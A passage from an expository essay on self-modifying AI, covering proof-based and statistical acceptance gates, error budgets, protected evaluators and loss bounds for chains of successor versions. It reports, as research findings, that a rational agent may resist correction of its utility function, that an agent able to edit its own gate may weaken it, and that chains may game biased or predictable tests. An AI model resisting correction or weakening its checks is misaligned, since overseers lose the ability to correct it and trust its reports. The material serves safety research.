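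Gumbau Mezquita's results about testing are better supported. Suppose testers try version 10 on inputs 0 to 10, version 11 on inputs 0 to 11, and so on. Version 10 could pass all its tests and get every input above 10 wrong, and version 11 could fix only the answer to 11. If this pattern continues, every version passes all its tests but gets only finitely many inputs right. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to any check that observes a program on a finite set of inputs at each stage and accepts it if it behaves correctly on all of them. Unlike the six-task chain, the construction needs programs written to fit the tests.

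A proof works from a program's code instead of sampling its behaviour, and a finite induction can cover infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita's reasoning that a check which finishes can inspect only a finite part of a program's behaviour is therefore not an argument against proof.

### Choosing programs with proofs

Undecidability means that any given algorithm fails on some programs, but a designer doesn't have to judge every program and can build one that the algorithm handles correctly. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this argument for AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always meets a given standard. But a designer can start with a finite set of components that provably meet the standard and combine them only by operations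 that preserve it. This gives an infinite family of systems that all meet the standard. For instance, a neural network layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes, so any finite stack of layers also finishes.

Melo and colleagues propose a filter for properties other than stopping. A judge function checks each output of the network, and the system replaces any output that fails with a default that passes. If the network and the judge always stop, and a passing default exists for every input, then every output of the system meets the judge's standard, whatever the network has learned. Successors could replace the network any number of times without losing this guarantee, as long as they kept the filter. The filter takes extra computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that does not check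 late answers would not protect against losing them.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that considering only finite machines that always stop doesn't help, because no algorithm can certify properties across all possible finite hardware configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But designers need a guarantee only for the machines they will actually use. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can settle the question for any single finite configuration, although it may take impossibly long. A system that moves to new hardware would need a new proof, but not one for every possible computer.

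Gumbau Mezquita also concedes an exception that matters more for self-modification. If a system is allowed to make only certain kinds of change, its rewriting rule might never destroy the property, and then the theorem doesn't apply. This restriction takes away some of the system's capacity to improve. Gumbau Mezquita is less willing to accept a system that stops after each rewrite and waits for a proof of safety, arguing that no general guarantee covers the renewed check. But the check can reject every rewrite that lacks a valid proof and still be correct about those it accepts, so it doesn't have to settle every case.

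A small, fixed proof checker can do part of a supervisor's job without being a general, self-modifying AI. This gives a similar answer to the paper's argument that any system able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general, self-modifying AI. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the supervisor's own reliability is therefore undecidable, and that adding a supervisor for the supervisor just repeats the problem.

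Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, noted that programs designed with a specific goal avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem. It is still difficult to decide what counts as an improvement. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, neither is clearly better overall. A proof of improvement needs a formula that weighs chess against poker, and any skill the formula leaves out can decline from one version to the next.

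Yampolskiy also expected errors to accumulate. Bugs that don't hurt performance are hard to detect, and they may build on one another over generations until the system malfunctions or misjudges its successors. This could happen even if every proof in the chain is valid, because some bugs, like the one in the compression program's archive-header code, aren't covered by any theorem.

### The price of demanding proof

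Moser and colleagues' theorem rules out a check that never accepts a false improvement and never misses a real one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by rejecting everything or by accepting everything. A more useful way to meet the first is to accept a candidate only with a proof, in a fixed sound system, that its true score is higher. Everything the check accepts is then a real improvement, but it misses infinitely many other real improvements.

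With the simple score, a proof that a successor is better must establish that the successor outputs 1 and that the current version doesn't. A record of the successor's run is enough to prove the first part. The second part is harder because the current version may score 0 by running forever, and no record of a run can show that it never stops.

Suppose the current version searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem (positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ and *n* greater than 2) and outputs 1 if it finds one. It will search forever, so its true score is 0. A successor that immediately prints 1 is an improvement. But a check that requires proof of improvement could accept the successor only with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to find.

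In other cases the proof doesn't exist. If a sound proof system could prove of every program that runs forever that it does so, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it runs forever. Eventually, either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. So for any sound proof system, there is a program that runs forever but that the system can't prove runs forever. Every candidate that outputs 1 is an improvement on that program, and the check must reject all of these infinitely many candidates. Stronger axioms would let some of them through, but infinitely many would always remain, and each added axiom is another assumption that could be false.

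Missing an improvement adds no error to the chain. The current version stays in place, or the search looks for another route. We also can't infer what proportion of improvements the check misses from the fact that it misses infinitely many, because it can accept infinitely many too. A designer who starts from a version with provable behaviour may rarely meet the unprovable cases.

The proportion can still be high in practice. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, measured it for a check meant to accept safe changes and no unsafe ones. The check uses a number *L* that limits how much a system's behaviour can change for a given change in its parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. If the present behaviour is at least a distance *m* from anything unsafe, any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. The check accepts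 those changes and rejects all larger ones, including many harmless ones.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. The check accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. Its guarantee against accepting unsafe changes was conditional, because at that size Scrivens had to estimate *L*. The guarantee was unconditional only up to 17,408 parameters. If the estimate is too low, the check will accept changes that are too large, and every step in a chain that relies on the same estimate can fail for the same reason.

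## The case for error budgets and outside checks

A rule that accepts only provable improvements keeps errors out, but it also rejects many good changes. Some researchers think a long chain can tolerate checks weaker than an unbroken series of proofs. On this view, a lasting guarantee requires that the risks of all the steps add up to a small total, and that something the system can't rewrite decides what counts as an improvement.

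### Risks that shrink

In arguing for proof, Yudkowsky assumes that every modification carries the same risk. One reader replied that the risk could shrink with each modification. If the chance of a critical failure is 0.01 at the first modification, 0.001 at the second, 0.0001 at the third and so on, the chances add up to 0.0111…, or 1/90, over an endless chain. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure can't exceed that sum, whether or not the failures are independent.

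Another participant asked why the risks would shrink. People or lesser AIs might solve problems for the system as it went along, but the participant thought this was implausible at the scale required. The reply was an analogy with the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows much more reliably.

An analogy doesn't establish how fast the risk per step shrinks, and that rate determines whether the sum of the risks stays below a fixed limit. Risks of 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually passes any limit. The sum grows slowly and is only about 0.21 after a billion steps.

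Designers don't have to hope for falling risks, because they can demand stronger evidence in each round. Yudkowsky doubted that tests could supply enough. He asked how anyone could show that a failure probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The answer he got was that it depends on the claim. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of *n* independent trials overstates the true average by *m* or more:

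P(overstatement of at least *m*) ≤ e^(−2*nm*²)

With *m* = 0.01, about 1.2 million trials bring this chance down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it is easy to be confident about an average. Yudkowsky's point still holds for rare disasters, which barely affect an average.

### The arithmetic of an error budget

An error budget fixes the total risk α in advance and divides it among the rounds. The simplest way is to allow round *i* a risk of α/2ⁱ, since α/2 + α/4 + α/8 + … = α. If α is 5%, the first round gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the tenth about 0.005%.

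Suppose each test case gives a score between 0 and 1, and the system accepts a new version if its average beats a fixed bar by at least *m* = 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, a version that is really no better than the bar passes with probability at most e^(−2*nm*²). Setting this equal to α/2ⁱ gives the number of cases:

*n* = ln(2ⁱ/α) / (2*m*²)

Round 1 needs about 4,600 cases and round 10 about 12,400. If the system instead runs the old and new versions on the same cases and averages the differences, each difference can lie between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide, so the system needs four times as many cases, about 18,400 for round 1 and 49,600 for round 10.

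Halving the risk allowance every round makes it needlessly small late in a long chain. An allowance of α/[*i*(*i*+1)] for round *i* also adds up to α, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, but it shrinks much more slowly.

| Round | Cases needed with α/2ⁱ | Cases needed with α/[*i*(*i*+1)] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 9,600 |
| 100 | 90,400 | 15,300 |
| 1 billion | 866 billion | 55,600 |

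The 55,600 cases support only a claim about the average, whereas showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion trials.

An error budget can cover a billion proposals, but they can't all be measurable improvements on one bounded score. A score that can't exceed 1 has room for at most 50 gains of 0.02. If a billion accepted changes each raised it, their average gain could be at most one billionth, and by the same formula, detecting a gain that small would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ cases.

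### How a budgeted gate works

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most the total error budget. This holds however the rounds depend on one another, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

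The procedure fixes the candidate and the rules of the test, sets aside part of the error budget, and only then draws the test cases. Failed attempts also use up their share, and restarting the system doesn't reset the count. Without these precautions, a system could keep submitting the same useless change. If the change had a 2.5% chance of passing each time, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

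The test can be a series of bets. The starting stake is 1, and each case is a bet of a fifth of the current money, which grows by 20% if the new version does better and falls by 20% if it does worse. If the new version is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The gate can check the results after every case and accept the change as soon as the money reaches 40. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. A fixed-sample test doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a run of good results that passes the test by chance.

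*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate. The agent's language model stays frozen, and only its strategy instructions and the surrounding prompts, tools and limits can change. A ledger records each decision and how much of the budget it used. The bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. Sengupta found that one natural-looking schedule for an endless chain uses about 1.69 times the budget, which would turn a 5% limit into roughly 8.5%.

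A gate can also track gains. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks an agent used to fail from those it used to pass. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks. A change adds 0.10 to its overall score through the tasks it used to fail, and shifts its average score on the other 60% by at most 0.05. That shift can lower the overall score by at most 0.03, so the overall gain is at least 0.07. The gate subtracts an allowance for measurement error from this minimum and accepts the change if the result is positive. If the risks of all rounds add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the whole run gains at least the sum of these results over all accepted changes.

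### What the gates let through

Wu and colleagues tested their gate in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, on a program that chooses how finely to divide an interval when it integrates a function numerically. When the program kept any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement, while none did with the gate. The share of tasks solved at the end rose from 75.8% to 77.7% with the gate, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations.

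The budget itself contributed little to this success. A gate that allowed a 5% risk in every round, with no overall limit, also made no errors and had smaller drawbacks. In a second, artificial experiment, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were cases of accepting a change that had no effect. Where the larger of the possible gains was only 0.10, the budget also cut the number of useful changes per run from about 1.3 to 0.3. Forty rounds are too few to show the advantage a budget should have in a very long chain.

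Other budgeted gates have accepted even less. With one language model, Sengupta's full system solved 34 of 52 software problems, while a control with the algorithms turned off solved 29. With another model, the scores were 28 and 24. But the gate on the agent's changes to itself was off in those runs because it took too long. When Sengupta ran that gate alone, it accepted no changes, and the unchanged agent solved 36 problems. The same configuration scored 29 in one run and 36 in another, a bigger difference than the gains attributed to the full system.

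Cai and colleagues had an agent propose 288 changes to the way it solved data-science problems, and their gate approved two. Repeated tests on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals, depending on how the agent generated them, met the target. Further runs of one rejected change provided evidence of a real improvement that the original test had been too small to establish.

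In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead budget the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, so each acceptance leaves more room for later ones. They compared their gate with others on three benchmarks and two language models, over 30 rounds with five repetitions. Of the changes accepted by a gate that kept anything with a higher validation score, 45.59% were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for their gate. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate, which limit the risk for the whole chain, accepted a total of three changes across all their runs.

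With 200 validation cases, Hoeffding's inequality would require a measured gain of about 0.19 over the old version in the first round of a 5% budget.

A limit on the share of bad changes guarantees much less over a long chain, though. At 2.78%, a billion accepted changes would include about 28 million bad ones. Bad changes also did less damage in these short runs than one might expect. Runs with the careless gate gained 23.6 percentage points on average, compared with 24.8 for Gao and colleagues' gate.

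Budgeted gates may eventually stop accepting anything. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 if the evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, because the allowed risk keeps shrinking. Making the tests larger over time can prevent this. Cai and colleagues study a gate that tolerates an average change of 0.05 on tasks the agent used to pass. If tasks are scored only pass or fail, this gate can't approve anything once the agent fails fewer than about 4.8% of its tasks, even with perfect measurements. A second version of the gate, which measures each candidate's actual losses, can keep approving changes past that point. But in the worst case, the minimum number of trials for a reliable test at least doubles each time the remaining room for improvement halves.

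### Changes that make later learning fail

A self-modification can raise a system's current score but make it harder for the system to learn later. A system that learns from examples needs enough of them to tell a pattern from a coincidence, and how many it needs depends on the variety of rules it might adopt. One measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. If the rules can do this with 1,000 inputs, some rule will fit those inputs perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the system has learned anything.

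Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this to learners that change their own set of rules. Under an ordinary learning guarantee, a learner given enough examples will probably get close to the best available rule, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the set of all rules the learner could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

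In one example, the system sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree *d* can sort *d* + 1 points in every possible way. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so the system may keep finding reasons to raise it. Each increase can look harmless, but without a cap on the degree, no number of examples is always enough to learn from.

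Proof alone doesn't prevent a self-modifying agent from damaging itself. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that changes itself only after formally proving that the change immediately raises its utility. They show that it can still destroy its ability to learn if its utility function includes a bonus for flexibility. A Gödel machine has some protection if its axioms describe the later loss correctly, because its utility function covers its whole lifetime and would count that loss.

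One remedy is to accept a change only if it reduces the error on validation data by a set margin and the new version stays within a family of rules that the designers fixed beforehand. A single statistical bound then covers every rule in the family, so the designers can reuse the same validation data for any number of rounds without increasing the total risk, and they don't need to divide an error budget among the rounds. The margin also limits the number of accepted changes. If each change must cut the error rate by at least 0.01, a system that starts at 0.30 can accept at most 30.

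The theorem concerns the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well with far fewer examples than such bounds require. A system that crosses their boundary loses the guarantee but may keep learning.

### A reference outside the chain

All these guarantees rely on some part of the system staying unchanged. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to test data, the acceptance rule and the budget records in a protected layer that no candidate can bypass or rewrite. Changing that layer requires a separate justification. Wang and colleagues likewise require the gate to stay fixed, or to change only in ways that keep its cap on the reachable rules. They warn that an agent free to edit its gate may have a reason to weaken it, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. Schmidhuber's machine has no protected layer for its software.

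A protected test can still be a poor one. Moser and colleagues suggest using a quick test in each round and occasionally running one with a longer time limit. In their example chain, where scores rose while value fell, a limit of 12 seconds instead of 10 would have revealed the loss. This longer test has to compare the current version with version 0, so the designers need to keep a working copy of version 0. If the search for changes adapts to the schedule of the longer tests, it is an open question how much damage can occur between them. The search might also adapt to the longer limit, sacrificing answers that take 21 seconds if the test allows 20.

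Comparing with the original version also guards against an accumulation of small losses that the gate permits. Gao and colleagues count an accepted change as unacceptable only if it lowers the true score by at least a set tolerance, which was 0.10 in their main experiments. Ten changes that each lowered the score by 0.09 could therefore take it from 0.95 to 0.05 without any of them counting as unacceptable. No such decline occurred in their tests, where the largest average drop was 0.27 percentage points. But a similar problem is known in the approval of medical software, where it is called bio-creep.

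People can provide another outside reference. The theorem that no automatic check accepts every real improvement and nothing else applies to programs that always finish. It doesn't rule out a check that consults a person, because that isn't such a program, though this is no evidence that people judge well. MOSS, a self-modifying agent system that Cai and colleagues describe, requires its user's approval before putting each change into service and can return to the old version if the new one fails its health checks. User approval is practical for occasional changes, but at ten minutes each, a billion changes would take one reviewer about 19,000 years without a break. In a long chain, people could examine only a sample, or only changes to the most critical parts.

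### Systems that correct their own errors

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a reason why risks might fall without ever-larger tests. He argued that a system which is only roughly right at first may get closer to right over time. A corrigible system, in his sense, helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system and correct any mistakes. If they want its successors to be corrigible too, it will try to build them that way. Christiano compared the acceptable starting points to a broad basin, in which a system that starts off-centre tends to move towards the middle. Designers then wouldn't need to specify the goal exactly and preserve it perfectly.

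To keep error from growing without limit, the versions have to correct enough of the error they inherit to offset the error they add. If every version removes half of the error it inherits and adds 0.01 of its own, the error settles at 0.02. If the versions correct nothing, the error grows by 0.01 with each version.

The argument also assumes that the initial error doesn't affect the system's willingness to accept correction. A robot that has the wrong figure for its motor's top speed can learn the right one from its overseers, but a robot that misunderstands who its overseers are, or what it means to help them, may reject the correction or pass the misunderstanding on. Christiano argues informally and doesn't specify how large the initial error can safely be.

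Corrections must also keep working. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on Wang and colleagues' theorem to argue that unrestricted self-modification could make them less effective. If the range of rules a system can adopt keeps growing, a limited number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases. Optimisation could also make the system harder to update. Self-correction therefore can't simply replace a protected reference, because the system may need that reference to stay correctable.

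### A biased test stays biased

An error budget covers sampling error, the chance that the new version scored well only because of which test cases were drawn, but not the error from a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the new version in each round writes longer answers than the last, and the test overstates its gain by 0.05 as a result. A version that is really 0.01 worse than the bar then appears 0.04 better. It passes with probability at least 97.5% with the 4,600 cases of round 1, and at least 99.995% with the 12,400 cases of round 10. The extra cases were meant to make the gate safer, but here they make it more likely to accept a worse version. If each newly accepted version becomes the new bar, ten rounds of this raise the measured score by 0.40 and lower the true score by 0.10.

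A biased test is a common-cause failure, like a false axiom. With a 5% error budget and a 1% chance that the test is biased, the total risk is at most 6% for a chain of any length, and more testing of the same kind doesn't reduce the 1%. Wu and colleagues say that budget accounting can't repair a misspecified objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator.

Some bias comes from the chain itself. If the system sees its results on the validation cases and uses them to propose its next change, it gradually adapts to those cases. Gao and colleagues correct for this by making the test for accepting a change stricter when a case has been used before. In one experiment without the correction, 23.33% of the accepted changes weren't improvements, and a strong enough correction brought this to zero. But their guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and they can't calculate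 the exact size needed from the data. Sengupta has a similar problem with changes that alter the tasks the agent later meets. Sengupta's gate subtracts an allowance for this effect, but a person has to choose the size of the allowance, and Sengupta leaves open whether the combined system is safe.

Yudkowsky said he would accept a statistical method that made failures rare enough, provided its assumptions were true. He expected that condition to be the main difficulty. Proofs also depend on true assumptions, but tests can expose false ones because they run on the actual machine. If a disk operation fails once in a thousand times, 10,000 trials will produce about ten failures, while a proof that assumes a much lower rate would not reveal the error. For the delivery robot that taps its own sensor, a test helps only if it counts the parcels without relying on that sensor.

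## Does an inherited error grow?

With the test that favours long answers, each round adds 0.05 to the gap between the measured score and the true one, so after ten rounds the gap is 0.50. The error from a false axiom that every version inherits doesn't have to add up like this. If all versions judge by the same standard, and that standard is roughly right about each of them, the total loss has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

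### A limit on the total loss

An acceptance standard is the measure of value by which a version judges a proposed successor. Suppose it stays fixed along the whole chain. Let *S*ᵢ be the score it gives version *i*, and *V*ᵢ the true value of that version. Suppose also that the score is always within ε of the true value and never falls from one version to the next. Then after *n* rounds

*V*ₙ ≥ *S*ₙ − ε ≥ *S*₀ − ε ≥ *V*₀ − 2ε

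The left-hand inequality holds because the score of version *n* is at most ε too high. The middle one holds because the score hasn't fallen since version 0, and the right-hand one because the score of version 0 is at most ε too low. The true value can therefore fall by at most 2ε, however long the chain is.

For example, if the standard is accurate to within 0.02 and version 0 is worth 0.80, no later version is worth less than 0.76. The whole loss can occur in the first round, if the standard rates version 0 too low by 0.02 and version 1 too high by 0.02. If each change must raise the score by at least *m*, the guaranteed minimum after *n* accepted changes rises to *V*₀ + *nm* − 2ε. With *m* = 0.01, every version after four accepted changes is worth at least as much as version 0.

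The harm an error does depends on how much it varies between versions. An error that is the same for every version does none. A standard that overstates them all by 0.30 still ranks them correctly, because the 0.30 cancels in each comparison.

ε must cover every version the chain reaches, including programs that nobody has written yet, and this is the hard condition to meet. No small ε meets it for the test that favours long answers, because that test's error grows with every version. In the falling-score chain of Moser and colleagues, version 0 has the maximum true score but a time-limited score of zero, so ε is as large as the whole scale and the bound rules nothing out.

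The standard also has to stay the same, because changing it could allow another fall of up to 2ε. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' statistical gate guarantees steady improvement only if all versions share one utility function.

The same reasoning applies to a single choice among several options. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if each option's estimated value is within ε of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the best option leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, the choice is certain to be right. This bound compares the choice with the best available option, which is a stricter standard than version 0, because a chain could satisfy the bound on its total loss and still miss nearly everything it might have gained.

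### What perfect optimisers lose

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that, by that stricter standard, a perfect optimiser loses nothing by being able to modify itself if it judges changes in the right way. At each time step, the agent in their model acts on the world and picks the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected sum of these utilities, multiplying the utility of each later step by a further discount factor γ, a number below 1. The Gödel machine is one of their examples of such an agent.

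The result depends on how the agent values its options. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would set the agent's utility to 1 whatever happens.

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It issues the command, since no outcome could score higher, and has no further reason to win at chess.
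- An "ignorant" agent judges by its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would stay in charge. Self-modification then appears to make no difference, so the agent may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges by its current utility function and predicts what its successor would actually do. It rejects the command because the successor would play worse chess.

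The theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy acts just as well by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. An agent with an optimal policy won't adopt a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting that successor would lower expected utility. The successor it does adopt must therefore also act optimally, and the same argument applies to the next one.

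The result holds only if neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs depend on the modifications. It also covers only situations the agent can reach, so a successor might have terrible plans for situations that its predecessors' choices have ruled out.

The proof does not require the original utility function to be correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified it incorrectly and later tried to change it, a realistic agent would resist. The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility according to its current beliefs. It could then keep a wrong world model indefinitely. In both cases the error stays the same size because the agent has a reason to preserve it.

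### Four kinds of small error

No real system optimises perfectly with perfect knowledge. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but allow four kinds of small error. They measure the loss at step *t* as the best expected value available from then on minus the value the agent, as modified by then, will get. They don't discount this loss back to the start, so a disaster at step 1,000 counts in full.

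The most any agent can get is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100, so each loss can be read as a percentage of that maximum.

| What is wrong | Upper limit on the loss from step *t* | With a maximum value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility: each step's utility is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 for ε = 0.01 |
| Belief: the probability of any event at the next step is off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 for ε = 0.01; 2 for ε = 0.0001 |
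| Discounting: the agent uses γ when the correct factor is a larger number, γ′ | about (2γ′ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ′), where γᵏ = ½ | 42 for γ = 0.98 and γ′ = 0.99 |
| Choice: the agent's first decision falls short of the best by up to ε, by its own utility and beliefs | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, but 100 from about step 917, for ε = 0.01 |

Only the limit for errors of choice depends on the step number, *t*. The others are the same at every step, because an agent that optimises perfectly using slightly wrong knowledge keeps doing so. By the theorem for perfect optimisers, it never adopts a successor that would do worse according to that knowledge.

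The 2ε argument limits the loss from errors in utility. If each step's utility is off by at most 0.01, the total value of any plan is off by at most 1, so choosing the wrong plan loses at most 2. Tětek and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit. One action is really worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both. The agent may then take the worse action forever and lose 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 2. In a similar example where each error is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the agent still loses 0.5 on average.

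An agent whose discount factor is too low takes quick rewards at the expense of larger later ones. With a discount factor of 0.98, the next 34 steps carry about half the total weight, so the agent could be indifferent between full utility for 34 steps followed by nothing, and nothing for 34 steps followed by full utility forever. If the correct factor is 0.99 and full utility counts as 1 per step, the first plan is worth 29 and the second 71. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can therefore lose the agent 42.

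When an agent has all four errors at once, its worst-case loss is at most the sum of the four limits.

### Why small errors of belief can be so costly

An error of 0.01 in utility can reduce the agent's total utility by at most 2, because these errors only add up, with each step contributing up to 0.01 more. An error of the same size in belief could lose the agent almost all the utility it would otherwise get, because a mistaken prediction changes which situation the agent expects to be in, and that changes every later prediction.

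Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which the agent gets a utility of 1 at each step until an action fails, and 0 from then on. A careful action never fails, while a careless one fails 2% of the time. The agent believes that both fail 1% of the time, so both of its probabilities are off by 0.01 and it has no reason to prefer the careful action. Always being careful is worth 100, but always being careless is worth only about a third of that, because the agent will probably fail within the first 35 steps.

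This example loses about two-thirds of the maximum, less than the 99.5 in the table. The formula for belief gives an upper limit that Tětek and colleagues prove accurate only to within a factor of 2, so for an error of 0.01 the worst case lies between two-thirds of the maximum and almost all of it. Random errors of belief cause smaller but still substantial losses, averaging about 11 in an example where each probability is off by 0.01 in a random direction.

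Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, arrived at half of the same formula from a different direction. They asked how far a wrong world model can distort the estimated value of one fixed plan. The real future and the predicted one share at least 1 − ε of their probability after one step, and at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after *t* steps. With ε = 0.01, the overlap may be only 37% after 100 steps. The resulting limit on the error in a plan's value is

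1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This limit is 49.7 when ε is 0.01. Lobel and Parr show that the limit is exact by giving a pair of two-state worlds that reaches it. In the real world, the agent stays in the good state for ever, but its model includes a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a worthless state. Choosing between plans can double the loss, as before, because the agent may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one it picks.

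Earlier versions of this limit let the error grow without bound. For an ε of 0.02, they allow an error of 198 in a value that cannot exceed 100, whereas the exact limit is 66. This improvement doesn't help much with patient agents. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that further progress has to come from how a system learns its model, not from tighter analysis.

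Another way to avoid accumulating error is to estimate the value of each option directly. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, simulating *H* steps can add as much as *H* times the error of a single step, and enough steps can make the estimate worthless. A direct estimate avoids this added error, but it still has to be accurate.

Whether an error of belief is small therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, most of the weight falls on roughly the next 100 steps. An error of 0.0001 per step gives at most about a 1% chance that predicted and actual events diverge within that time, and the limit on the loss is 2% of the maximum. An agent with γ = 0.9999 looks about 10,000 steps ahead, and with the same error, the limit on its loss is 9,999.5 out of a maximum of 10,000.

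All this compounding happens within a single version's predictions and doesn't get worse from one version to the next, so the limit on the loss is the same for version 50 as for version 1. But the loss may still be large. A chain with a belief error of 0.01 could lose two-thirds of its value at the start and stay at that level permanently.

### How an error of choice grows

An error of choice can start much smaller and end up worse. Suppose version 1 has exactly the right goals and an exact model of the world, but its decisions can fall short of the best by up to 0.01. One of those decisions is which successor to adopt. If the chosen successor and its descendants will lose δ from step *t* onwards, version 1 discounts that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ. It may accept any discounted loss up to 0.01, so δ can be as large as 0.01/γᵗ⁻¹.

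With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss increases tenfold about every 229 steps. It is 0.1 at step 230, 1 at step 459, 10 at step 688 and the maximum of 100 at about step 917. Tětek and colleagues prove that this can happen, with a chain in which each policy hands over to the next. The policies act perfectly for about 917 steps, and all later ones get nothing. Discounted to step 1, that loss is only about 0.01. The decline comes sooner with heavier discounting. With γ = 0.9 and the same error, the permitted loss reaches its maximum (now 10) at about step 67.

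The limit is an average over the possible histories, and in a particular history the loss can become total much earlier. If an event has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of occurring at the first step, version 1 could adopt a successor that gives up all later value if it occurs. The expected loss is about 0.01, so an agent with this error of choice might not avoid adopting that successor.

The problem arises because version 1 approves the whole future at once and gives almost no weight to the distant part. The agent's knowledge doesn't get worse along the way. If an agent can't modify itself and its policy is within 0.01 of the best at every step, it never loses more than 0.01 from any step onwards. The same limit could apply to a self-modifying agent if each successor had to come within 0.01 of the best from the moment it took over.

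In slides for a talk on the paper, Tětek and colleagues attribute the growth to exponential discounting. They leave the case of a finite lifetime without discounting to future work, but their short argument also applies there. If every step counts equally, γ is 1, and a loss that version 1 values at no more than 0.01 is still no more than 0.01 when it occurs.

How worrying these results are depends on strong assumptions: the agent can make any modification at any time, its errors never exceed ε, and nobody corrects it. The limits describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They studied the worst case to find out whether a formal guarantee is possible, which is also what matters for a chain of proofs.

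### Harm that grows while the error stays the same

The harm from the underestimated disk failure rate rose with use. An error that stays the same size can also do no harm for many versions and then suddenly do a great deal. Suppose a delivery robot's axioms put its battery capacity at 100 units of charge, but the battery holds only 97. Successive versions find longer delivery rounds, each with a valid proof that the robot will get home.

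| Version | Charge the round needs | Margin according to the axioms | Real margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 7 | The robot gets home |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 2 | The robot gets home |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | −1 | The robot stops on the road |

The error is 3 units throughout. The first two rounds seem to confirm the axiom, since the robot gets home as predicted. A charge gauge would have shown 7 units left instead of 10 after version 1's round, but the proofs don't require a gauge reading.

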